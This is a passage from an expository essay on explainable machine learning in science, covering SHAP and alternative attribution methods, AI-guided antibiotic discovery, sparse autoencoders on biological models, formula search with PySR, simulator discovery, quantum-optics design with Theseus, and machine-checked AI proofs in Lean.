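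LIME, another popular method, makes altered copies of a case (5,000 by default), runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. The weights serve as the explanation.

### Why correlated inputs cause trouble

Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP programs fill the gap with values from other cases and average the outputs. If the inputs are correlated, this can produce impossible cases. To explain a prediction about a tall adult, a program might keep the height of 190 centimetres and fill in a weight of 20 kilograms from a child's record. The model wasn't trained on anyone like this, so its output may be unreliable, but the program still uses it to calculate how much each input contributed to the prediction.

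As an extreme example, suppose two genes are always both on or both off, and half of all people have them on. The disease risk is 0.9 with both on and 0.1 with both off. Four models predict these risks exactly and differ only in their outputs for people with just one gene on, who don't exist. The table gives the SHAP credit for a person with both genes on, measured from the average risk of 0.5.

| Model | Output with only A on | Output with only B on | Credit for A | Credit for B |
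|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Uses only B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Needs both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Erratic on unreal cases | 0 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

Going by the last model, a scientist would conclude that gene A slightly protects against the disease. Nothing in the data supports that.

A program could instead fill in only realistic values, so that B is always on when A is. Each gene would then get 0.2 for all four models. But someone would have to estimate which combinations are realistic, which is hard, and a gene the model ignores would still get credit.

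Rawal and colleagues designed Rule of Thumb to avoid unrealistic cases altogether. It measures how much knowing an input helps to predict the model's output. In its simplest form, it approximates the output C(x) by

C(x) ≈ G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

where G is the best guess with no inputs known, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the adjustment for learning that input j has the value xⱼ. While fitting these adjustments, the program hides inputs at random, so the estimate has to be reasonable whichever inputs are visible. It uses only outputs that the model has already given for real cases. In the gene example, all four models would therefore get the same explanation. If the program hides each gene half the time and minimises the squared error, each gene gets about 0.27.

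Rawal and colleagues compared the methods on a well-known diabetes dataset. For one 30-year-old patient, the model's predicted probability of diabetes was 0.235. According to both SHAP and Rule of Thumb, the patient's glucose level lowered the probability most. But the patient's age raised the probability according to SHAP and lowered it according to Rule of Thumb. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because SHAP measures how the output changes when the age changes, while Rule of Thumb measures what output usually goes with an age of 30.

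Rawal and colleagues then transformed the data so that age had no correlation with diabetes, and trained a model on the result. Rule of Thumb assigned age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME both assigned it some. They count the SHAP and LIME results as errors and attribute such errors to unrealistic inputs.

The test is less decisive than it looks, because an input can be uncorrelated with an outcome and still matter in combination with another input. For example, a staircase light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on, so Rule of Thumb gives both switches zero credit. SHAP gives each of them half, which is more accurate because both switches control the light. Age might likewise change what a given glucose level means, in which case SHAP and LIME may have described the diabetes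 model correctly.

Better evidence about unrealistic inputs comes from models built to deceive. These models predicted loan approvals or reoffending, using gender or race for real cases but switching to an irrelevant input when a case looked artificial. In each of ten experiments, Rule of Thumb identified the true input as the most important in more than 89 per cent of cases. SHAP and LIME exceeded 5 per cent only once. Scientists don't deliberately build such models, but the experiments show how far a model's behaviour on unrealistic cases can determine the explanation.

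Rule of Thumb is limited as a source of hypotheses because it makes no causal assumptions. It would rate a shadow's length as important for predicting a flagpole's height, even though the height determines the shadow's length. It is a good way to find out which inputs carry information about an outcome, but a scientist still has to work out why they do.

### The antibiotic study

The best-known success of the procedure is the search for new antibiotics in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, which Wong, Zheng and colleagues published online in *Nature* in 2023. They wanted drugs against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium whose resistant form, MRSA, causes dangerous infections. Their explanations were pieces of molecules, which are more useful to a chemist than a list of credits.

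Wong and colleagues first tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the bacterium growing and which harmed human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. Such a network gives each atom a list of numbers describing it, repeatedly updates each list using those of neighbouring atoms, and then combines the lists to predict the molecule's activity or toxicity. They ran the trained networks on 12,076,365 compounds and looked for those with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity.

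To find out why the network scored a compound highly, Wong and colleagues used a search that removes parts of the molecule step by step and runs the network on what is left. The goal is to find a small connected piece that still gets a high score, which they called a rationale. Compounds that share a rationale may belong to the same structural class, a family built around a common core. A new class is valuable because bacteria that resist existing drugs are less likely to resist it.

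The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Active compounds were more common in the classes the rationales had suggested, which is evidence that the explanations contained real chemical information. One class worked against MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, another group of hard-to-treat bacteria. The bacteria did not readily develop resistance to it, and it reduced MRSA infections in mice.

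A rationale shows which part of a molecule the network associates with activity, but not how that part kills a bacterium. Wong and colleagues used rationales to find the class of compounds, and investigated the mechanism separately in the laboratory. Their experiments suggested that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterium's membrane, which the bacterium needs to produce energy.

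The class does not seem to have reached trials in people. After the discovery, MDedge reported that Phare Bio, a nonprofit co-founded by the project's leader, James Collins, would do the clinical testing. *Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics*, a page from MIT's Antibiotics-AI Project that lists the team's papers up to 2026, features newer compounds instead. They include DN1, which a generative model designed from scratch and which works against MRSA in animals, and A1, a compound against gonorrhoea that blocks the enzyme alanine racemase. Slow progress is normal for antibiotics, and *Combating Antibacterial Resistance* (2026) reports that most antimicrobials AI has helped to discover are still in preclinical development.

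### Sparse autoencoders

Attributing a prediction to individual parts of the input is less helpful when the input is a protein or DNA sequence, because a single letter means little by itself. Some researchers therefore look for meaningful patterns in the model's internal activity.

A protein model represents each amino acid by a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, at every layer. A single number in this list tends to respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model keeps track of more patterns than it has numbers. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns the list into a much longer list of features and then rebuilds the original from it:

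f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the original list, f is the list of features, and x̂ is the rebuilt version. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training tunes W, V, b and c. The first part of the loss penalises differences between x̂ and x. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are above zero at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then collect the sequences on which a feature is most active and try to work out what those sequences have in common.

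In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou extracted features from ESM-2, a model that learned about proteins by filling in hidden amino acids. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, covering up to 143 concepts. When they examined the model's individual neurons instead, at most 46 per layer had a clear match, covering 15 concepts.

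Some features also pointed to gaps in biologists' records. One feature was active on the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. It was also active on a protein whose database entry did not mention the motif, and a second database confirmed that the protein has it. Researchers got this finding from a model and then checked it, though against existing records and not in a laboratory. The finding is also modest because it added one protein to a known family without revealing a new mechanism.

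Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) applied the same technique to Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. They found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. The model had learned these without labels. But biologists could recognise the features only because they already knew about gene boundaries and prophages. A feature that matches nothing known could be a discovery or an accident of training, and researchers would need an experiment to find out which.

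Neuroscientists have begun to use sparse autoencoders too. An article in The Transmitter mentions one fitted to a transformer that had learned from calcium imaging, a technique that makes active neurons light up. Scientists now need models of their scientific models, an irony noted in the article. The extra model also brings its own errors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several autoencoders on the same language model, changing only the random starting point. For one large autoencoder, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. A biologist who studies a single feature should therefore check that it reappears in repeated training runs.

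Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team was shifting to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Scientists can manage with much less, since one feature that suggests a good experiment may be enough.

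### When equally accurate models disagree

The four gene models made identical predictions for every real person, but SHAP still produced different explanations for them. Breiman described this problem in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The effect is the main weakness of the procedure, because a scientist who trains and explains only one model will not see the explanations that other models would have produced.

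The Markup, a news organisation, wanted to know how Amazon ranks products but had no access to Amazon's system, so it trained a model to imitate the rankings. Rawal and colleagues repeated this with two random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. The forests had different settings but were equally accurate, at 69 per cent. In the first, SHAP gave the most weight to whether a product was an Amazon brand, followed by its reviews. In the second, SHAP weighted the features differently. Amazon could dismiss either explanation as a result of the choice of model. A scientist's model of a disease has much the same problem, because it also imitates a system whose workings nobody can look up.

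Rule of Thumb avoids this problem because it can work directly from Amazon's real rankings. It also assigned high importance to whether Amazon itself was the seller, a factor that explanations of the imitation models had not revealed. A scientist studying natural outcomes could likewise apply it to the measurements without first training a separate model, but the result would still be a list of what predicts the outcome.

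Disagreement also appears in drug discovery, although the evidence is less clear-cut. Onawole, Blaskovich and Zuegg, in *A Framework for Evaluating Explainable AI in Antimicrobial Drug Discovery*, trained three models on 43,777 compounds tested in laboratories against *Staphylococcus aureus*. Accuracy here means the chance that a model ranks a random active compound above a random inactive one.

| Model | What it takes in | How the team explained it | Accuracy |
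|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Counts of 85 chemical groups | SHAP | 79% |
| Convolutional network | The molecule written as a line of text | Hiding one symbol at a time | 83% |
| Graph network | Atoms and bonds | Blanking out one substructure at a time | 85% |

The team then looked at three families of antibiotics, including penicillin's. Chemists have known for decades which core structure makes each family work, so they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Only the graph network passed all the team's tests. The random forest failed to pick out the cores, and the text-based network's explanations contained serious chemical mistakes.

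The most accurate model also had the best explanations, so the results don't quite support Onawole and colleagues' conclusion that predictive performance does not go together with good explanations. Each model had its own explanation method, so it isn't clear whether the models or the methods caused the differences. Crisis Response Journal's *Can we trust AI to fight superbugs?*, a short summary of the published version, makes the milder claim that the graph network offered the best balance of accuracy and explainability. The study does show that a chemist who had trained only the random forest would have had a usable predictor and a misleading account of why the drugs work.

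Training many models and comparing their explanations is an easy precaution. If every accurate model relies on the same input, that input probably carries information that the other inputs lack. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. With the pneumonia X-rays, every accurate model might rely on the scanner mark, and their agreement would only make the engineers trust the mark more.

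An experiment can distinguish between explanations that fit the existing data equally well. If two genes are always on together, observational data would not show which one causes the disease, however many people were studied. Switching off gene A alone, in cells or in an animal, would rule out at least some of the possibilities. In the antibiotic study, the team bought compounds that contained the suggested substructures and tested them on bacteria. A chemist can also test whether a substructure is essential by changing it slightly and checking whether the activity disappears.

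This makes the procedure most useful where tests are quick and cheap. A growth test on bacteria costs little, so a team can test many wrong hypotheses for each right one. Basing a clinical trial on a SHAP plot is much riskier. Astronomers and climate scientists often can't intervene, so they have to look for natural cases in which one of two correlated inputs changes without the other, or use simulations, which are only as good as the theory behind them.

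Scientists can also learn from an accurate model without relying on attributions of credit. Boge describes how they can look for a second model, made of quantities they already understand, that reproduces the first one's predictions. In particle physics, Faucett and colleagues did this in 2021 by comparing a network's decisions with decisions based on variables drawn from physics. If a few such variables match the network, physicists can reason with them directly. Several sets of variables may match equally well, so choosing between them can still require an experiment. Boge cautions that physicists have done this on well-understood benchmark data, and that it may be much harder where nobody knows which quantities to try.

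## Training models whose output is itself an explanation

Some researchers train models that people can read directly. The output might be a formula, a program that simulates a mechanism, or a diagram of an experiment. Because the whole model is readable, it doesn't need a separate explanation method that could misdescribe how it works, though the model can still be wrong about the world.

### How a search for formulas works

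In ordinary curve fitting, a scientist chooses the form of an equation and a computer finds the numbers in it. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the equation's length. Ten symbols make 10¹⁵ strings of length 15, not counting the different values the constants could take.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program that searches for formulas by a process modelled on evolution. PySR stores each formula as a tree, with each symbol as a node. The tree for m₁m₂/r has a division at the top, with m₁ × m₂ on one branch and r on the other, so it has five nodes: m₁, ×, m₂, ÷ and r. By default, PySR measures a formula's complexity by counting its nodes.

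With its default settings, PySR works roughly like this:

1. It creates 40 separate populations of 1,000 small random formulas.
2. It picks 12 formulas at random from a population and compares how well they fit the data, with an adjustment that stops any one level of complexity from taking over. The best of the 12 wins nine times out of ten.
3. It copies the winner and makes a random change, called a mutation. It might replace a plus sign with a times sign, delete a branch, or turn r into r × r.
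4. About once in a hundred times, it takes two winners and swaps branches between them, which is called crossover. Swapping the denominators of m₁m₂/r and (m₁ + 3)/r² gives m₁m₂/r² and (m₁ + 3)/r.
5. It puts the new formula in place of the oldest one in the population. Replacing the oldest instead of the worst helps to prevent the search from settling on one kind of formula too early.
6. After many such rounds, it simplifies the formulas, tunes their constants, and moves some formulas between populations.

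PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally because a useless formula can be one step away from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x is always zero, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y. Throughout the search, PySR records the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity.

The main alternative is sparse regression, which *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) also describes. The scientist writes a list of candidate terms, such as x, x² and sin x, and an algorithm called SINDy finds the fewest terms whose weighted sum describes how the system changes. This takes relatively little data, and scientists can build in known constraints such as the conservation of energy. But the method only applies where a fixed list of terms is enough, as *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) points out.

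A third method, AI Feynman, uses a neural network to look for ways to split the problem. If the unknown formula is a function of x multiplied by a function of y, the program can search for each separately. With ten symbols, two searches for strings of length 7 cover 2 × 10⁷ possibilities, compared with 10¹⁴ for one search for strings of length 14.

### Choosing a formula from the list

PySR's list usually contains several formulas that someone could defend, and the most accurate is often the longest. To choose one, PySR calculates how much the logarithm of the error falls for each node added since the previous formula on the list:

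score = (ln E₁ − ln E₂) / (C₂ − C₁)

Here E₁ and C₁ are the error and complexity of the previous formula, and E₂ and C₂ are those of the new one. Imagine a physicist with data on the force between pairs of bodies, in units that make the gravitational constant 1. The search returns three formulas:

| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁m₂/r | 5 | 0.10 | – |
| m₁m₂/r² | 7 | 0.001 | 2.3 |
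| m₁m₂/r² + 0.01rm₁m₂ | 15 | 0.0009 | 0.013 |

The second formula has two more nodes than the first and divides the error by 100, so its score is ln(100)/2, or about 2.3. The third has eight more nodes than the second and removes a tenth of the remaining error, so its score is about 0.013. The physicist would choose the second formula by score and the third by accuracy alone.

Choosing formulas by score helps exclude terms that only fit noise, but it can also exclude a real cause. In the earlier example of crop yields, leaving out magnesium raises the error from 4.00 to 4.04, even with unlimited data. Adding magnesium takes four nodes (a plus sign, a weight, a times sign and the variable), so its score is ln(4.04/4.00)/4, or about 0.0025. An agronomist who chose by score would probably drop magnesium, although it affects the yield. The best formula by simplicity, like the best by accuracy,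 is therefore not necessarily the true one.

A readable formula may also be true without explaining much. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) counts a model as interpretable if someone can trace concisely how its output follows from its input. Kepler's third law meets this standard as easily as Newton's law of gravity does. Cranmer treats rules like Kepler's as a first step towards theory. Kepler found his by looking for patterns in Tycho Brahe's astronomical observations, and it helped lead Newton to his law of gravity. Max Planck's formula for the radiation from hot objects also began as a fit to data and later inspired quantum mechanics.

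### Recovering the law of gravity from orbits

In the study with the orbit-predicting transformer, the formula search returned five wrong laws. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had earlier found the right one with the same kind of search, in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022; journal version 2023). They used the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals. They trained on 30 years of data and kept the next three for testing.

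They didn't search the orbits directly, because that would have taken far too long. They first trained a graph network, in which each body is a node and each pair of bodies is joined by an edge. For each edge, a small neural network calculates an interaction from the pair's relative position and from one adjustable number per body. They built several assumptions into this network:

- The interactions on each body add up.
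- The two bodies in a pair act on each other with equal and opposite strength, which is Newton's third law of motion.
- A body's acceleration is the total interaction divided by its adjustable number, which is Newton's second law with that number as the mass.
- The law is the same everywhere and in every direction.

The network had no information about how the force depends on distance or mass, or about the masses themselves, except that the Sun's was set to 1. Training therefore had to find the force and the masses together. The learned masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average, with the largest errors for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Venus, which has no moon.

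Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on 500 examples of the interactions that the small network had calculated, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in the formulas. PySR tested more than 100 million formulas, and Newton's law of gravitation scored highest. When they replaced the small network with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6 per cent.

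The formula was also more accurate than the network it came from. The network's predicted orbits began to drift from the true ones after several months, while the formula with the new masses did as well as Newton's law with the correct masses. The network's errors varied from place to place, and a short formula was too simple to reproduce them.

This was a favourable case, though. The positions came from a NASA service that calculates them by fitting a physical model, including gravity, to observations, so they were much cleaner than raw measurements and already followed the law that the team hoped to find. The built-in laws of motion also helped a great deal. They made one part of the network represent a force, which gave the formula search a quantity that follows a law. Lemos and colleagues say they could not have recovered the law without such assumptions. Their result shows that scientists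 who already know how forces produce motion can use a network to find an unknown force, but not that a network can work out mechanics from orbits alone.

Cranmer, who also worked on this project, now wants to do something similar with much larger models trained on many kinds of scientific data. The Institute of Astronomy, Cambridge, says that such models sometimes predict better than physicists' best theories, and that the aim is to turn what they have learned into theories people can read.

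### Programs that simulate a mechanism

Many mechanisms have too many parts for a single formula, so scientists describe them with a simulator, a program in which each piece of code represents part of the mechanism. Writing one takes expert knowledge and a lot of trial and error. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl divide the problem into constraining models, building them and interpreting them.

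All three also worked on a method for the building step. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSMC, in which a language model writes simulators and an algorithm decides which ones to develop further. A scientist supplies the data and a description of the problem, and the algorithm repeats three steps. It weights each simulator by how well it accounts for the data. If a few simulators have most of the weight, it copies those and drops weak ones. It then asks the language model to revise some of the simulators, showing it their earlier versions and comments on how those performed.

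The weight is the probability of the observed data under the simulator, averaged over all plausible values of its unknown numbers. An invented example from pharmacology shows why the average matters. After an injection, the amount of a drug in a patient's blood falls quickly for an hour and then slowly for a day. The language model has written three simulators:

| Simulator | Probability of the data at its best settings | Share of plausible settings that fit | Average |
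|---|---|---|---|
| The drug stays in the blood until the kidneys remove it | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.0001 |
| The drug also moves between the blood and one kind of tissue | 0.02 | 50% | 0.01 |
| The drug moves between the blood and two kinds of tissue | 0.03 | 10% | 0.003 |

(For simplicity, each simulator gives the data its best probability at the settings that fit and zero at all others.) The first simulator can't produce a fall at two different speeds. The third fits best when tuned, but only a tenth of its plausible settings fit. The second therefore gets the most weight, about 76 per cent. It also provides an explanation that a pharmacologist can test. In this explanation, the drug's level in the blood falls quickly as the drug enters the tissue, then slowly as the drug comes back out and the kidneys clear the blood. If so, tissue samples should show the drug building up while its level in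 the blood drops.

So the averaging penalises needless complexity without a separate length penalty. It also lets the algorithm keep several rival mechanisms with their weights, whereas a scientist who asked a chatbot for an explanation might get just one fluent account.

For most simulators, nobody can calculate the probability of the data exactly. ModelSMC estimates this probability by running each program many times and using another pretrained network. Wahl and colleagues prove that an ideal version, with exact probabilities and a language model that has some chance of writing every possible mechanism, would converge on the correct weights as the number of candidates grows. The real version has neither, and a mechanism unlike anything in the scientific literature may never come up as a candidate.

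Wahl and colleagues tested ModelSMC on made-up problems and on real data from neuroscience and pharmacology. They report that it found simulators with interpretable mechanisms, and that their output resembled the real data more closely. That is a good sign, but a close fit doesn't show that the mechanism is correct. A program with a section labelled "tissue" can match the blood samples even if the drug is binding to a protein in the blood.

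These models are also harder to interpret than a formula, since the programs can run to hundreds of lines. *Models at the speed of thought*, an article in The Transmitter on AI coding in neuroscience, predicts that some AI-guided discoveries will be artifacts of the search. It compares these discoveries to the elements that astronomers proposed in the 1860s after they began to study sunlight with the spectroscope. One of those elements, helium, exists. The astronomers inferred another, coronium, from an unexplained green line in the light of the Sun's outer atmosphere, but decades later physicists traced the line to iron that had lost half its electrons.

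### Quantum experiments as graphs

Physicists who design experiments with light have an exact theory of what each design will do, but they may still not understand why a particular design works. Mario Krenn, a physicist who works on AI for science, had this problem with an early program that searched for new ways to entangle photons, which means to link them so that no separate description of each photon is complete. In 2014, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the program combined lasers, beam splitters and other equipment at random and calculated the result. It found some solutions, but physicists could take weeks or months to work out why one worked.

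Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues designed the program Theseus to produce solutions that physicists could reason about without exact calculation (*Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*, 2020). Krenn and Champion recall that Henk de Regt's account of understanding helped to inspire the program.

Theseus represents an experiment as a graph. Each vertex is a path that a photon can take to a detector. Each edge is a source that sometimes emits a pair of photons, one into each of the two paths it joins. The edge's colour records a property of the photons, such as their polarisation, and its weight determines how likely the source is to emit them. In many experiments, physicists keep only the runs in which every detector registers exactly one photon. In the graph, these runs correspond to sets of edges that touch every vertex exactly once.

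Four photon paths, a, b, c and d, can be drawn as the vertices of a graph. Blue edges join a to b and c to d, and stand for photons in state 0. Red edges join a to c and b to d, and stand for photons in state 1. The two blue edges together touch every vertex exactly once, and so do the two red ones. No mixed pair does, because a blue edge and a red edge always share a vertex, as anyone can check by drawing the graph. The four photons are therefore either all 0 or all 1, and quantum mechanics combines these two possibilities into a single entangled state, known as a GHZ state.

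Theseus starts from a graph with every possible edge, which for this problem is 24. It adjusts the weights to minimise

L = (1 − F) + α Σ|ω|

where F measures how close the experiment comes to the desired state (1 is perfect), the ω are the edge weights, and α sets how strongly the program favours small weights. If F is above 0.95, it removes an edge and adjusts the rest again. It continues until it can't remove another edge and still reach the target. The final graph has little in it that doesn't contribute to the result.

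One target was a GHZ state of six photons with three possible values each. Physicists had shown that this kind of equipment could not produce the state perfectly. Starting from 135 edges, Theseus found a small graph that approximates it as closely as desired. The graph gives each of the three wanted outcomes a weight of ω and leaves one unwanted outcome with a weight of ω³. Probabilities are proportional to the squares of these weights, so the unwanted outcome's share is ω⁴/(3 + ω⁴). Lowering ω from 1 to 0.5 cuts that share from 25 per cent to 2 per cent, but also makes useful runs a quarter as common. Krenn and colleagues saw that the solution works by weakening the edges that contribute to unwanted outcomes, and they could then apply it to more photons and more values without running the program again.

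Another target was an entangled pair that physicists know is ready to use because some extra detectors click. The main difficulty is that these detectors can all click when no pair has come out. Theseus found a design in which this false alarm can happen in two ways with opposite signs, so they cancel. Krenn and colleagues say nobody had explored this idea, and they extended it by hand to pairs with any number of possible values.

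The simpler representation also made the search much faster. Of 81 known states, the earlier program had found 51 in 150 hours of computing. Theseus found 51 in less than 15 minutes and 76 within two hours. The speed matters because Theseus must readjust the weights each time it removes an edge. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) presents an open-source successor with 100 designs. Krenn and Champion report that their group still uses generalisations of Theseus for most of its design work.

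The evidence that people understood the designs comes from the physicists who built the program. But they showed their understanding by extending the designs to new cases, the kind of test de Regt asks for, and other physicists can check those extensions. The method depends on having an exact theory and a notation that suits it. Biologists have neither for a whole cell, so they couldn't simply prune a cell model in the same way.

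### What readable models cost

The most obvious drawback is lower accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on the problem. The gravity formula beat the network because the data followed a short law. In the experiments on context length, however, the Newtonian network was less accurate than the Keplerian one, and in Leo Breiman's chlorine project a large decision tree succeeded where standard statistical methods did poorly. A team can measure the loss for its own problem by testing its best short formula and its best network on the same held-out data.

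The loss is likely to be largest in messy systems, where many causes each contribute a little and a short formula has to leave most of them out. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) notes that many complex behaviours have resisted mechanistic explanation, and suggests that neuroscientists may need to rethink what it means to understand them.

Vinuesa and colleagues argue that scientists may accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a general mechanism. This makes sense if they plan to apply the model to new conditions, where a network that did better on familiar cases may fail. Lemos and colleagues point out that their formula should work for a galaxy, while their network is reliable only for systems like those it was trained on. A weather forecaster who needs tomorrow's temperature has less reason to give up accuracy, and can use the network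 for the forecast and the simpler model for understanding.

Another drawback is that the answer depends on which variables and terms the scientist supplies. For example, gravity pulls a pendulum back towards the bottom with a strength proportional to sin θ, where θ is its angle from the bottom in radians. If a scientist gives SINDy a list of powers of θ but no sines, the best short answer will be close to θ − θ³/6. At 30 degrees this differs from the true value by less than 0.1 per cent. When the pendulum is balanced upright, the true value is zero, but the formula gives about −2, a push away from the bottom twice as strong as gravity's greatest pull.

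Choosing the right variables can be the hardest part of a discovery. Vinuesa and colleagues note that putting the Sun at the centre came before Kepler's laws and made them possible. They suggest finding good variables automatically with an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and rebuilds the data from them. For a video of a pendulum, the numbers could be its angle and how fast the angle is changing. But a network can rebuild the video equally well from scrambled combinations of the two, and the equation for those may be long and hard to recognise.

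Formula searches have become much better at recovering known equations, but finding the mechanisms behind them remains much harder. 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a Chinese news article on work at Tsinghua University, reports that one system recovered 93.69 per cent of the formulas in a standard test. It also reports that an AI agent tested on a benchmark for mechanisms recovered 35.00 per cent of the laws but only 13.75 per cent of the mechanisms behind them.

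A wrong formula is easier to refute if it is short, because people can work out where to test it. A physicist who reads θ − θ³/6 can see that the two terms cancel at about 140 degrees, so the formula predicts that a pendulum on a rigid rod would stay balanced there. Releasing the pendulum at that angle would refute the formula.

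## Machine-checked proofs that people do not yet understand

Unlike a formula for a pendulum, a theorem doesn't need testing by experiment, because a correct proof covers every case. People often worry that opaque models will fail on new cases, as the pneumonia network would at a third hospital, but a theorem carries almost none of this risk once a computer has checked its proof. Mathematics is therefore a good place to ask what an explanation is worth when people can already rely on the answer. The question became practical in 2026, when AI systems began to prove famous conjectures faster than mathematicians could read the proofs.

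### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematicians usually write proofs in words and symbols, and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, every step must follow from axioms or earlier results by a fixed rule, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. If the kernel accepts a proof, someone who knows nothing about the subject can be nearly certain that the theorem, as written in Lean, is true.

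Writing a proof that a computer can check used to take experts years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, reports that in September 2026 a group of Anthropic's AI agents wrote such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. By November the agents needed 30 hours.

A theorem as written in Lean may not be the one mathematicians had in mind. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0, which makes (a − b) + b = a false when a is 2 and b is 3. If someone copies a conjecture into Lean without allowing for this, an AI system may prove a different and much easier statement, and Lean's kernel will accept the proof. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, but not the proof.

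The kernel can also have bugs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes that past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1. But as of 20 November 2026, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. AI proofs in ordinary prose are less dependable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived.

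Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't show why the theorem is true. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n² (1 + 3 + 5 = 9). One can prove this by noting that n² plus the next odd number, 2n + 1, is (n + 1)². One can also picture an n-by-n square of dots and add an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots to make the next square. Unlike someone who knows only that Lean accepted the proof, someone who has seen the picture knows where the odd numbers come from and might try the same thing with a cube, whose successive shells have 1, 7 and 19 dots.

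### The four-colour theorem and Thurston's view

Mathematicians argued about such proofs long before AI could prove anything difficult. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand. The computer then worked through the list, showing in each case that a four-colouring of some smaller map would give a four-colouring of the whole. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't exist.

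Critics of the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem complained that nobody could check the computer's work by hand, and that even people who trusted it didn't learn why four colours are enough. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that the proof checker Coq verified from start to finish. That answered the first complaint but not the second, since the proof was still a long list of cases.

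The mathematician William Thurston thought the second complaint was the important one. In a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he argued that few people had seriously doubted the theorem, but they wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result. In his view, the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and proving theorems is one way to do it. His example was the derivative, which can be thought of as the slope of a curve, a rate of change, or the best straight-line approximation near a point. These descriptions are logically equivalent, but someone who knows all of them can solve problems that someone who knows only one cannot.

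Thurston also described how one prover can drive others out of a field by getting too far ahead. Early in his career he proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians left the field and warned students away from it, though he thought interesting questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining the background ideas, and other people proved many theorems of their own.

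### The proofs of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles made of many small constraints. Imagine a list of equations such as x − y = 3 and y − z = 5, where the numbers go round a clock with k hours. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find: choose x, and each equation gives the next value. If only 99 per cent of them can hold, this method breaks down. According to the conjecture, on a clock with enough hours it is NP-hard even to tell such a list from one in which at most 1 per cent can hold. (A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.)

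Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, started reading OpenAI's that night. Her husband, Aaronson, published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what the central device was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. Aaronson added that apparently almost none of the released proofs had yet been understood by any human.

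Proofs of this kind encode each variable's value as a long string and test the string by making small random changes. A correct string should nearly always pass, and an incorrect one should usually fail. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which searches OpenAI's October proofs for reusable tools, identifies the new device, whose random changes almost never affect a correct string. These changes also limit how complicated the patterns in an incorrect string can be, so that an existing theorem by Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra can handle the rest. The Lean version has 475 files, partly because it proves several earlier theorems from scratch.

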